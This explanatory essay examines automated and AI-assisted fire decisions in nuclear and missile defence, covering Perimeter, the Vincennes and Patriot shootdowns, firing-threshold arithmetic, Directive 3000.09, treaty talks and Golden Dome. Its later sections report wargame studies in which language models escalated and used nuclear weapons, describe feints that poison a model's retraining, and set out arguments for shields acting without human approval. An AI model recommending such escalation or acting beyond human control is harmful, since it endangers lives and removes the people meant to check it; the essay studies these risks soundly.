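On 31 July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, mentioned Perimeter during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. He told Trump to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand", as the system is also known, could be, while joking that it did not exist. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia.

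The exchange is a poor substitute for the openness Yarynich wanted. He thought each side should understand the other's command system, so that neither would expect to win by destroying it. Medvedev did not say who would decide, when the system would be on, or whether people could stop it. That vagueness made the threat somewhat stronger, but it gave other governments no help in judging how Russia would react in a crisis.

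### Promises of human control

In 2022 Britain and France made a commitment similar to the American promise to keep a human in the loop. On 16 November 2024, two months before Joe Biden left office, he and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. It was the first such joint statement by American and Chinese leaders, but it defined no terms and included no means of verification.

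American law goes a little further on one point. In the defence authorization act passed in December 2024, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This is a policy statement, not a ban with penalties. A 2023 bill would have prohibited spending federal money on a system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

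None of these is a treaty, and Russia is party to none of them. Their wording also leaves gaps, as Perimeter shows. With officers in the bunker, Perimeter would satisfy a promise of human control over the decision. A government might claim that even the automatic version would, because people had chosen to switch it on. The American phrase about positive human actions is stricter because it covers carrying out an order, but a crew that turned keys whenever a light came on could still satisfy it.

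A more useful pledge would require the human decision to come after the attack it answers, from someone with evidence beyond the system's own report. It would still be hard to verify. According to Thompson, the Soviet Union did not tell even its own arms negotiators about Perimeter, so they could have signed such a pledge without knowing that their country was breaking it.

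## Weighing a wrong shot against a missed attack, and limiting the authority to fire

A promise of human control settles who decides to fire, but not how sure that person should be. That depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, F the cost of a wrong shot, and M the loss that firing would avert if the attack is real. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the object is harmless with probability 1 − p. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Firing is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

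p > F ÷ (F + M)

M is smaller than the full harm of the attack, because the shot may miss. If a missile would kill 40 people and a shot stops it seven times in ten, M is 28 lives.

### Three cases

The figures below are assumptions, and they count only lives.

| Case | F | M | Fire if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast, low object closing on a ship | 0.2 | 28 | 0.7% |
| Unidentified aircraft that may be an airliner | 290 | 28 | 91% |
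| Nuclear retaliation on a warning | 100 million | 1 million | 99% |

Suppose that nine in ten harmless radar contacts that look like a sea-skimming missile are decoys or interference, and the tenth is a friendly jet with two people aboard. A wrong shot then kills 0.2 people on average, and the ship should fire even if 99 in 100 alarms are false. If the ship is short of interceptors, F must also include the harm from a later missile that it could not stop.

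The result is the opposite for the airliner. In the invented example for the Vincennes, the chance of an attack is 98 percent based on the two false reports, which is above the threshold, but about 9 percent based on the true readings. To justify firing at 9 percent, M would have to be ten times F, or 2,900 lives. With M at 28, the captain would have to value one sailor's life as highly as those of about 100 passengers. The threshold falls as the threat grows, though. If the attacker could sink a ship with 350 people aboard, M would be 245 and the threshold 54 percent.

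Retaliation cannot stop the warheads already in flight. At best it destroys weapons the enemy has held back, so M is small compared with the harm from the war that a mistaken launch would start. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, far below 99 percent. If the calculation also counts the people retaliation would kill on the other side, M is probably negative, in which case no probability of attack would be high enough to justify launching.

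A defender can also work out how strong the evidence must be. Since the odds after a report equal the odds before it times R, R must be at least (F ÷ M) ÷ (odds before). Suppose a wrong shot by a Patriot crew in 2003 would kill two airmen (F), and firing at a real missile would save seven soldiers on average (M). With nine missiles to 41,000 friendly flights, the odds beforehand that a target was a missile were about 1 to 4,560. To justify firing, a reading would have to be about 1,300 times likelier from a missile than from a friendly aircraft. With 900 missiles, it would have to be only about 13 times likelier.

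### What waiting is worth

A defender can often wait and look again. The evidence improves, but M shrinks as the attacker gets closer. Call the part of M that waiting would lose d, and suppose that by the end of the wait the defender will know for certain what the object is. Waiting then costs d if the attack is real and nothing if it isn't, so its expected cost is p × d. Firing at once is better only when

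p > F ÷ (F + d)

Because d is smaller than M, this threshold is higher. If waiting will bring only partial knowledge, the right threshold lies between the two.

Suppose waiting lowers a ship's chance of stopping the unidentified aircraft from 70 to 60 percent. Then d is 4 lives, and the ship should fire at once only if p is above 98.6 percent. As the last useful moment approaches, d grows to equal M and the threshold falls back to 91 percent. A short delay might cut the chance of stopping the sea-skimming missile from 70 to 50 percent. That makes d 8 lives and the threshold 2.4 percent, so the ship should still fire early, even on fairly weak evidence.

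A nuclear force that can survive a first strike loses almost nothing by waiting, so d is close to zero and the threshold for launching on a warning is close to 100 percent. This is the argument for Perimeter and for mobile missiles. Leaders who expected to lose most of their missiles, as Surikov said Soviet leaders did, would put d much higher.

The defender can also make waiting less dangerous by putting a machine at risk instead of a crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who calls this "tactical patience." An uncrewed vehicle moves closer to find out whether a threat exists, and if waiting turns out to be a mistake, the defender loses a vehicle.

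### What the threshold leaves out

Nobody on the Vincennes or in Petrov's bunker had a measured value for p, the probability that the attack was real. A ship facing the sea-skimming missile hardly needs one, since it should fire whether p is 5 percent or 50. But when the threshold for firing is 99 percent, the defender must be confident that the chance of error from all causes, including ones nobody has thought of, is below 1 percent, and no warning system has a record long enough to justify that confidence.

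An enemy can also manipulate p. It can fly an attack along an airline route, or send false signals to trick a defence into firing on its own forces. Senator Ruben Gallego raised the second danger in June 2026, warning that adversaries might trigger accidents with "hastily fielded systems" so that allies would withdraw American access to their bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

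The calculation also leaves out deterrence, because it treats every alarm as a separate event. If an enemy knew that a president would retaliate only when doing so saved lives, it could expect no retaliation at all, and a first strike would look safer. This is a good reason to make retaliation credible, but not to launch on a doubtful warning, since a force that survives the attack can retaliate later.

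The calculation also doesn't settle who is responsible for a mistake. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports the UN's position that states and people remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. In practice, responsibility can be spread among so many people that nobody holds much of it. The programmers who wrote Patriot's criteria, the officers who chose its operating mode and the crews all contributed to the deaths in 2003, and Central Command disciplined nobody for the Hornet shootdown.

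Some people object to a machine choosing to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. The United States argued in a 2018 government paper that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. A person turned the firing key on the Vincennes, and the ship still killed the passengers of an airliner. The moral objection is weakest when a ship shoots down a missile, which has nobody aboard, and strongest when a weapon hunts people. Patriot and Aegis fall in between when the target might be an aircraft with a crew.

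### Limits on targets, places and times

Commanders can restrict a system to situations where F is low or M is high, instead of relying on an operator to estimate p. The simplest restriction is to a narrow class of targets. Brookings quotes an Army manual under which Patriot crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. They typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule would have protected neither aircraft in 2003, because the system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the Hornet as a ballistic missile. A limit on measured speed and height would have kept Aegis from firing automatically at Iran Air 655, though a corrupted track could make that limit fail too.

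Limits on where a system may fire work less well when the defender moves. The Vincennes chased gunboats until it was almost under a civilian airway, so a zone drawn around the ship would have moved with it and included the airliners. It is more useful to draw a zone where friendly aircraft are certain to be. The Gettysburg fired at jets coming in to land on its own carrier, and a corridor in which every shot needed extra confirmation might have protected them. But an enemy missile could fly down the same corridor.

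Authority can also expire unless someone renews it, which would have helped in at least two cases. A forced restart every eight hours would have kept Patriot's clock error at Dhahran small, though each restart would have briefly shut the system down. The order requiring American crews in the Gulf to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" stayed in force until after Iran Air 655 was shot down. Having to renew it might have prompted someone to ask about airliners. Perimeter, as far as anyone has described it, stays on until someone turns it off. An expiry date would have let an enemy wait for its authority to lapse, a serious weakness in a retaliation system.

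### Limits that apply once a target appears

Standby failed to stop an attack in one case and to prevent a wrong shot in another. The Stark's automatic gun was in standby when the missiles arrived, and the Hornet was shot down when an order to make launchers ready also released them to fire. On the Vincennes, "hold fire" did keep the automatic gun under human control, although nothing tested it. Standby is safer when only one deliberate action can release the weapon, as with the Army's later Weapon Safe setting.

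A warning before firing helps only if an innocent pilot will hear it and can respond. The airline pilot whom the Vincennes warned probably wasn't listening on either frequency, so his silence was almost no evidence that he was hostile. A flare would have been harder to miss. A warning can also come too late, as the Stark's first radio warning did when it went out after the Iraqi pilot had already fired.

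Checking a second sensor worked well in 1979, when raw satellite and radar data showed that a warning caused by a training tape was false. It failed when two Patriot batteries with the same radar and software both misidentified the Hornet.

Taking reversible steps before irreversible ones has perhaps the best record. In June 1980 American bomber crews started their engines on a false alarm and then shut them down. The Stark's captain could have turned his ship and readied its defences without endangering the fighter. Reversible steps can still alarm an opponent who sees them, and he may respond with steps of his own.

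Being able to abort a missile in flight gives a crew a few more seconds to reconsider. The missile that hit Iran Air 655 flew for 21 seconds, and nobody in the control room changed his mind in that time. The tactical director did not stop the missile that killed Nathan White either. On the Gettysburg, the order to cease fire took almost five minutes. People who have just decided to fire rarely look for evidence that they were wrong, so an abort works better if someone who took no part in the decision controls it.

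### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on delegated fire are in Directive 3000.09, the source of the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to many news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has explained that what is "appropriate" can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function. Commanders need not control each shot, since they can also exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to switch a weapon on.

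The directive includes several of the limits above. A system must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Displays must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, which the tactical director in the Hornet case had lost track of. The directive does not cover autonomous cyberspace capabilities.

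The deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon for urgent military need, but Congress must now receive notice of each waiver. Operator-supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from that review if their targets are equipment. The exemption also covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles.

This exemption makes sense under the threshold, because intercepting a missile has a low F and a high M, and delay is dangerous. But the directive doesn't define "time-critical" or "saturation", and a single ballistic missile is time-critical. Patriot's automatic mode could therefore have qualified in 2003, when friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles. The exemption considers urgency and the type of target, but not how many harmless objects are in the sky, and a crewed aircraft presumably counts as materiel too. Exempt systems must still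 pass tests in realistic conditions, so the testers would have to account for the ratio of friends to threats.

The exemption also depends on an operator who can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Hawley is sceptical of such requirements. Air defence had long operated under a rule of "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined, and he says decision makers thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet it. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

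The rules may soon change. A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon had apparently not published a replacement by the end of November, so the 2023 text remains the public rule. The law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, so they may learn of a new version before the public does.

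Other signs point towards more delegation. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which now envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On 28 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay (M) alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon (F), as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. This is sound advice as long as commanders estimate both, but the memo also requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation, which makes refusing harder than approving.

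Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require a way to stop autonomous weapons, a fallback to manual control and records of how the weapons selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The register may be the most valuable part, because near misses are far more common than shootdowns and would give commanders a better estimate of p. The draft also encourages the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

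### The treaty talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules should be binding.

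The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricting the rest (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Its reasons are both moral and legal. Parties to a war must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, and the ICRC warns that this is difficult when they cannot predict or limit what a weapon will do (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

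Such a treaty would probably allow an interceptor that can hit only incoming missiles, subject to restrictions. Patriot's automatic mode is a harder case when many friendly aircraft are nearby, because its operators could not reliably predict what it would hit. Compliance would also be difficult to verify, because an inspector could confirm that a Patriot battery can fire by itself, but not which mode its crew would use in war.

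At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the decision a missed opportunity.

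Support for new rules depends on how strict they are. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that want a preemptive ban. Around 100 asked for binding rules soon, and in October 163 backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding rules, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Russia did the most to obstruct the talks, according to a Guardian report relayed in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

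Campaigners blame the consensus rule. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the group's Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" it to block progress. Some observers and former military officers now suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could veto a text. Supporters could then agree on strict rules quickly, but those rules would not bind the large arms producers that stayed away.

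## Replacing fixed rules with learned models

Patriot, Aegis and Oko followed rules that people had written down, so investigators could read them after an accident. The RAF inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad and said what to change. To make a trained model, developers feed a program thousands of recorded or simulated tracks, each with a label such as "aircraft" or "ballistic missile". The program adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels, so nobody picks a limit for speed or height and there is no list of rules to read.

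In return, developers get a system that can use more context. People can write and check a rule only if it is short, so Patriot compared a handful of measurements with stored limits. A learned model can also weigh how a track moved half a minute ago, what nearby aircraft are doing, and combinations of readings that no programmer would think to write down. Older methods do seem inadequate for some tasks. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) quotes a request to industry in which the Pentagon says its existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects".

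### The Tornado as a training example

A model is most reliable on tracks like those it trained on. To classify the Tornado correctly, it would have needed examples of friendly jets descending towards a Patriot radar without answering IFF, and such flights are rare. If 1 aircraft in 500 returned with a failed transponder, and 1 in 20 of those descended straight at a battery, the 41,000 sorties of the 2003 campaign would have supplied about four examples. Most of those would probably have come after the Tornado was lost, in the first days of the campaign.

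So the developers would have had to think of the case in order to simulate it, and a programmer who had thought of it could also have narrowed the old rule. Simulation still has an advantage, because a computer can combine every approach angle with every equipment failure and cover cases that nobody imagined individually. But it can only do this if somebody includes equipment failures in the simulation.

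A model trained on the wrong data could have learned the same mistake that Patriot's programmers made. If every friendly aircraft in the data had a working transponder, a missing signal would have perfectly separated missiles from friendly aircraft, and training would have pushed the model to rely on it. The fault would then have been spread across millions of weights, so investigators could not have found it by reading them.

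Other radars might have shown the aircraft flying back from Iraq, which could have saved the crew, but the battery had no link to them. A learned model running in that battery would have had the same inputs as the old software, but it might have timed the decision to fire better. A model trained on complete tracks could estimate how often a track classified as an "anti-radiation missile" is reclassified within the next ten seconds, and hold fire when this happens often.

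One cautious design would keep the written rule and let the model only cancel the rule's threat labels. In 2003, Patriot's software labelled two friendly aircraft as threats, and both were shot down. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a model had cancelled nine in ten such false labels and wrongly cancelled 1 in 100 labels on real missiles. The expected number of friendly aircraft shot down would have fallen from 2 to 0.2, and the expected number of missiles missed out of nine would have been 0.09. These figures assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the rule's, which is optimistic because both use the same radar.

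### What "95 percent confident" means

Many classifiers turn their internal scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

share for one label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a model has only three labels, and a track scores 4 for ballistic missile, 1 for aircraft and 0 for anti-radiation missile. The softmax function converts these scores to 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent. The percentages must always add up to 100, so an echo that is none of the three still gets a label, possibly with a high percentage. In Hawley's account of the Hornet shootdown, the supposed missile was electromagnetic interference, which would be such an input. Engineers can add an "unknown" label or a separate check on how far a track lies from the training data. Either one needs a threshold, and setting it again means trading false alarms against missed threats.

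Even on familiar tracks, the model's percentage can badly mislead. Developers often train and test on roughly equal numbers of missiles and aircraft. If a model trained that way gives a track a 95 percent chance of being a missile, a missile is 19 times as likely as an aircraft to produce that result (95 ÷ 5). Multiplying the 2003 odds of about 1 to 4,560 that a track was a missile by 19 gives 1 to 240, a probability of about 0.4 percent. With 900 missiles instead of nine, the probability would have been 29 percent.

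Developers can correct for this if they know the proportions in the coming war, but nobody does, and the proportions can change within an hour. In its request, the Pentagon asks for "confidence-scored alerts", and operators need to know which mix of missiles and aircraft each score assumes. The Pentagon also allows up to five seconds between receiving data and displaying a result, though it prefers two. Against the Scud in the earlier example, five seconds would take a fifth of the crew's decision time.

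### An enemy who studies the model

Clouds fooled Oko by accident, but a shield also has to withstand deliberate deception. Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* lists the usual means: radar jammers, decoys that mimic missiles, and clouds of chaff. An enemy who knows the limits in a written rule can fly just outside them, but the defender knows those limits too and can guess how someone will exploit them. A learned model may have blind spots that its own developers have never found. Researchers have shown many times that carefully chosen changes to a picture, too slight for a person to notice, can make an image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence.

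Updates are also harder to check in a learned model than in written rules. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, who directs the Missile Defense Agency, told senators in April 2026 that during recent fighting his staff collected data from every weapon system daily, and that crews changed tactics within a day of seeing the enemy do so. The agency had sent out hundreds of updates in two years. When programmers change one written rule, they can usually tell what else it affects. Retraining can change a model's answers on tracks that it used to get right, so testers need to repeat all the old tests on each new version. An enemy who knows that new tracks will be used for retraining could also fly feints to make the model learn something false.

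### Golden Dome and the Army's network

Collins was testifying about Golden Dome, the missile shield for the whole United States that President Trump ordered in January 2025. It would connect existing defences with new sensors and orbital interceptors. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, its first stage is meant to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a strike that kills the country's leaders. Fear of such a strike on leaders also led to Perimeter. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates that it will cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system fully meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

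The Army has already taken a smaller step in the same direction by giving soldiers its Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which lets a crew use any connected radar with any connected launcher. Lieutenant General Francisco Lozano said at the same hearing that the Army has put a couple of IBCS control centres on Guam and begun sending soldiers there to train. IBCS is mainly networking, and the Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had been networked, even without a learned model. AI may be added later. In July Northrop Grumman, which builds IBCS, announced a partnership with an AI firm, Camgian, to bring AI into air and missile defence.

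The transcript of that hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), is more informative about money than about AI. In an hour of questions, no senator asked who would approve a shot. Guetlein said the programme would network the country's defences, automate them and use AI on more data "to get a better fire control solution", meaning which interceptor to launch, when, and where to send it. He called the command software a "glue layer" joining older systems machine to machine. Collins named AI and machine learning among the areas where his agency still has to build expertise.

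By September 2026 the programme had opened its first site and tested its command system twice, in December 2025 and again that summer, according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and that future tests depended on money Congress had not yet approved. Guetlein had told senators that the entire architecture was approved, but in October officers were still holding planning sessions on how people would operate it, and one said "there's a lot we still have to figure out" (Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026)).

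### Sorting tracks and holding authority

A missile shield could use a model to sort tracks without giving it engagement authority, though officials and contractors often talk about "AI" in missile defence as one thing. In its request, the Pentagon asks for alerts that can go to an analyst in the loop, to a human on the loop or straight into an automated process. Only the software's authority would differ between the three cases.

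Even if a person takes the last step, most of the decision may be made elsewhere. *The Golden Dome as a Service*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that companies could supply space-based interceptors as a service, with a government employee deciding only whether to fire. That employee would depend on what the companies' software showed, much as the Patriot crew at Dhahran depended on a range gate that discarded the Scud.

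Some in the industry want to go further. "The human is the weak point in the loop," said Patrick Biltgen, who led space AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, in SpaceNews' *Pentagon's Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). He thought "full auto mode" might be necessary in some scenarios, if it had been properly verified and validated. His colleague Dan Wald described a milder version to Defense One (2025), in which people move from in the loop to on the loop. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went furthest. She thinks hypersonic and massed attacks require command systems that decide without human input, according to Sherman's *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025).

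Booz Allen sells AI to the Pentagon, but the short time available supports at least part of the argument. An interceptor in orbit has at most a few minutes to hit a missile whose engines are still burning, and only if its orbit brings it within range. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, describe a large attack in which software must match hundreds of launches to interceptors within seconds. They support the programme and see no time for a person to decide on each shot.

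The harm a mistaken shot could do is harder to judge in orbit than beside a ship. A ship that fires at what only looks like a sea-skimming missile usually wastes an interceptor. A system that attacks climbing rockets would be firing over another country's territory, when a satellite launcher or crewed spacecraft also appears as a bright, rising object. In 1995, Russia took about eight minutes to recognize a Norwegian scientific rocket as harmless. A nuclear power that lost a harmless rocket to an American interceptor might not believe it was an accident.

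Gopalaswamy and Dant quote Guetlein as saying on 14 September that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. Base rates give this some support, since a smaller share of automatic shots would be mistakes in a heavy attack than in peacetime.

Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns what changes the level of automation. These questions matter most in a false alarm. In 1979 a training tape made displays in American command centres show a full Soviet attack. If those displays had set the level of automation, the tape would have removed people from the decision just when they were needed to check the raw data. Raising the level should require evidence from outside the tracks, such as confirmed explosions or an order from a commander with separate sources.

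Automatic systems can more safely issue warnings than fire weapons. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger public warnings within seconds with no person involved. Officials wrote the rules in advance and tested them against thousands of real launches. A false siren sends people to shelters unnecessarily, so F is small. An orbital interceptor would have a larger F and would not have been tested against thousands of real launches.

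### A record of the machine's reasons

The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* accepts that people cannot keep up with every choice, and asks instead that these systems be able to show how they made them. It wants three records from the moment of each decision:

- what the system observed and how confident it was, so that a reviewer can separate a poor decision from poor information;
- which options it had and how it scored each one;
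- which version of the model was running.

The essay rejects explanations that a second model writes afterwards, because they would be plausible but not necessarily true. It also notes that Directive 3000.09 does not cover the software that allocates sensors, bandwidth and interceptors, and that these allocations might decide much of a crisis.

The 2003 shootdowns show why such records matter. None of the battalion's data recorders was working on the night a Patriot killed Nathan White, and people still disagree about whether there was a track. With the three records, investigators could have settled that within days. But the records would have helped only later crews, not White, and a log of a model's scores does not explain why the scores were high. Investigators can, however, rerun a stored model with one input changed, which they cannot do with a tired officer. For example, they could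 switch the Tornado's transponder on in the data and see whether the label changes.

### Language models in simulated crises

The classifiers discussed so far label objects. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also read reports and recommend what a government should do. Researchers have tested them by putting them in charge of imaginary countries.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations interacting over 14 turns, each representing a day. In each run, one language model played all eight nations and another described the consequences of their actions. The nations could choose from 27 actions, ranging from waiting or negotiating to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios, which were neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five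 models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with people, which that study did not do. It gave 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected their responses.

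Two studies from 2025 suggest that escalation depends heavily on the model and its instructions. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter reused an earlier study's wargame design and found that escalation fell substantially when they made two simple changes of a kind any user could make.

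In the newest of these experiments, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose to give way, though some reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

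Payne's 95 percent figure describes behavior in his game, not the chance that an AI adviser would start a nuclear war. The game is about a nuclear crisis and offers nuclear options, and no one actually dies. More runs would make the figure more precise only for that game. His result could differ from Rivera's "rare cases" because the models are newer or because the game is different, and the two studies don't show which. Elbaum and Panter's result shows how much a few words can change such a figure.

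A single run of these games can disprove a promise that a model will never recommend a nuclear strike, but even a thousand peaceful runs would not prove it. The games can also show which conditions change a model's recommendations. The effect of a deadline matters most for a shield, because a defender nearly always has one.

### A test for Petrov's kind of judgement

The players in these experiments had to respond to a crisis, and no model had to judge from a warning screen whether an alarm was real. Petrov had to make that judgment, and he relied on knowledge from outside the alarm, about the system's flaws and how an American attack would probably look. A language model has read a great deal about both subjects, so it could plausibly make the same kind of argument.

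Replaying the known alarms would be a worthless test, because a program that always answers "false alarm" would get all four right. A language model would probably also recognize the September 1983 Oko alarm, with its five reported missiles, because its training data contains many accounts of the incident.

A useful test would need new cases, written by people who had no part in building the model. Some would have to be real attacks, including small ones, so that a model that doubts every alarm would fail. The model should give the probability of an attack, and the testers should check that about one in ten of the cases it rates at 10 percent are attacks. They should also give experienced officers the same cases with the same time limit. Finally, they should compare the model with a simple rule, such as doubting any alarm of fewer than 50 missiles, because a model that cannot beat the rule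 only adds complexity.

Some cases should test whether the model weighs its evidence correctly. A model fails if it becomes more confident that an alarm is false because radar screens are empty, at a stage when they would be empty even in a real attack. This is a failure even if the alarm is false. Other cases could include two agreeing sensors that share one faulty computer, or a message from a superior who is sure that the attack is real. Holbrook's volunteers often gave in to a robot that was guessing at random, and a model might also give in to a superior who is wrong.

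To be 95 percent sure that a model mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 false alarms for attacks, testers would need to see it handle about 300 in a row without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5 percent). They could do this in simulation, but no human officer could ever have such a record.

But all 300 would be invented by people, who could miss a case as Oko's designers did. A failure on this test would therefore be decisive, but a pass would cover only the kinds of false alarm that somebody had thought of. The Tornado's training data had the same limit. A pass would justify using the model to raise doubts about an alarm while a person decides, where its mistakes would waste some minutes, but it would fall well short of the 99 percent confidence that retaliation on a warning requires.

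Software that predicts a launch before it happens is the hardest to test. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI is entering nuclear planning this way, while officials give assurances that a human will be in the loop at the moment of firing. A missile alarm proves false when nothing explodes, but a prediction that an enemy is about to launch can't be checked that way. If nothing happens, the prediction may have been false, or the enemy may have changed his mind. If the government strikes first, nobody will find out whether the enemy would have launched.

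## An AI shield against threats other than missiles

A missile shield looks for objects built only for attack. Some writers also want AI to guard against engineered diseases, hacking, tiny weaponized machines and hostile AI. Such a shield would spend nearly all its time watching people do ordinary work.

### Drexler's active shields

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected people to build machines that assemble things atom by atom, and he worried that machines able to copy themselves might escape and turn the living world into more copies. Most people call this danger "gray goo", though Robert Freitas preferred "global ecophagy" in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000).

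Drexler thought that a dangerous replicator would be much easier to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. He doubted that a research ban would hold, or that rivals could keep a balance of power when a country one day behind might already have lost. He therefore wanted *active shields*, his term for "any automated or semiautomated system designed to protect without threatening".

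His main example was a missile shield in space that would fire only at a massive launch, whichever side it came from. Its builders therefore could not use it to blockade space or shoot down a rival's satellites. Other countries could inspect its design and parts. No general would command it from day to day, so it would hinder every army, as a mountain range does.

A shield that ignored small launches would have ignored the five false missiles that Petrov saw in 1983. But that rule would not have helped in 1979, when a training tape simulated a massive attack and officers ended the alarm by checking the raw data. Taking command away from generals stops them from misusing the shield, but it also leaves no one who could stop it during a false alarm.

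The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presents a newer version in *Defend Against Physical Threats*, which covers engineered pathogens, armed robots and nanotechnology. It argues that smaller and smaller groups will be able to cause more and more destruction, but that a world government strong enough to stop them all would be just as dangerous. Instead, it proposes many shields with different owners, which would monitor one another as well as everyone else.

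Other proposals differ in how much they would leave to machines. Splitting Infinity's *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues that protection in a world with AIs should come first from technology and then from policy. That technology could include defences that never choose a target, such as better locks. At the other extreme, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three ways to stop a hostile AI that had already spread around the world: specialized AI to hunt it down, a global internet shutdown, and a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics. All three had uncertain chances of success and could do great damage to bystanders.

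### Why a shield might have to act alone

Advocates argue that an attack run by AI could be over before a person had understood the first alarm, so a shield that waited for approval would be useless. If the harm were also permanent, as with a released pathogen, nobody could make up for the delay later.

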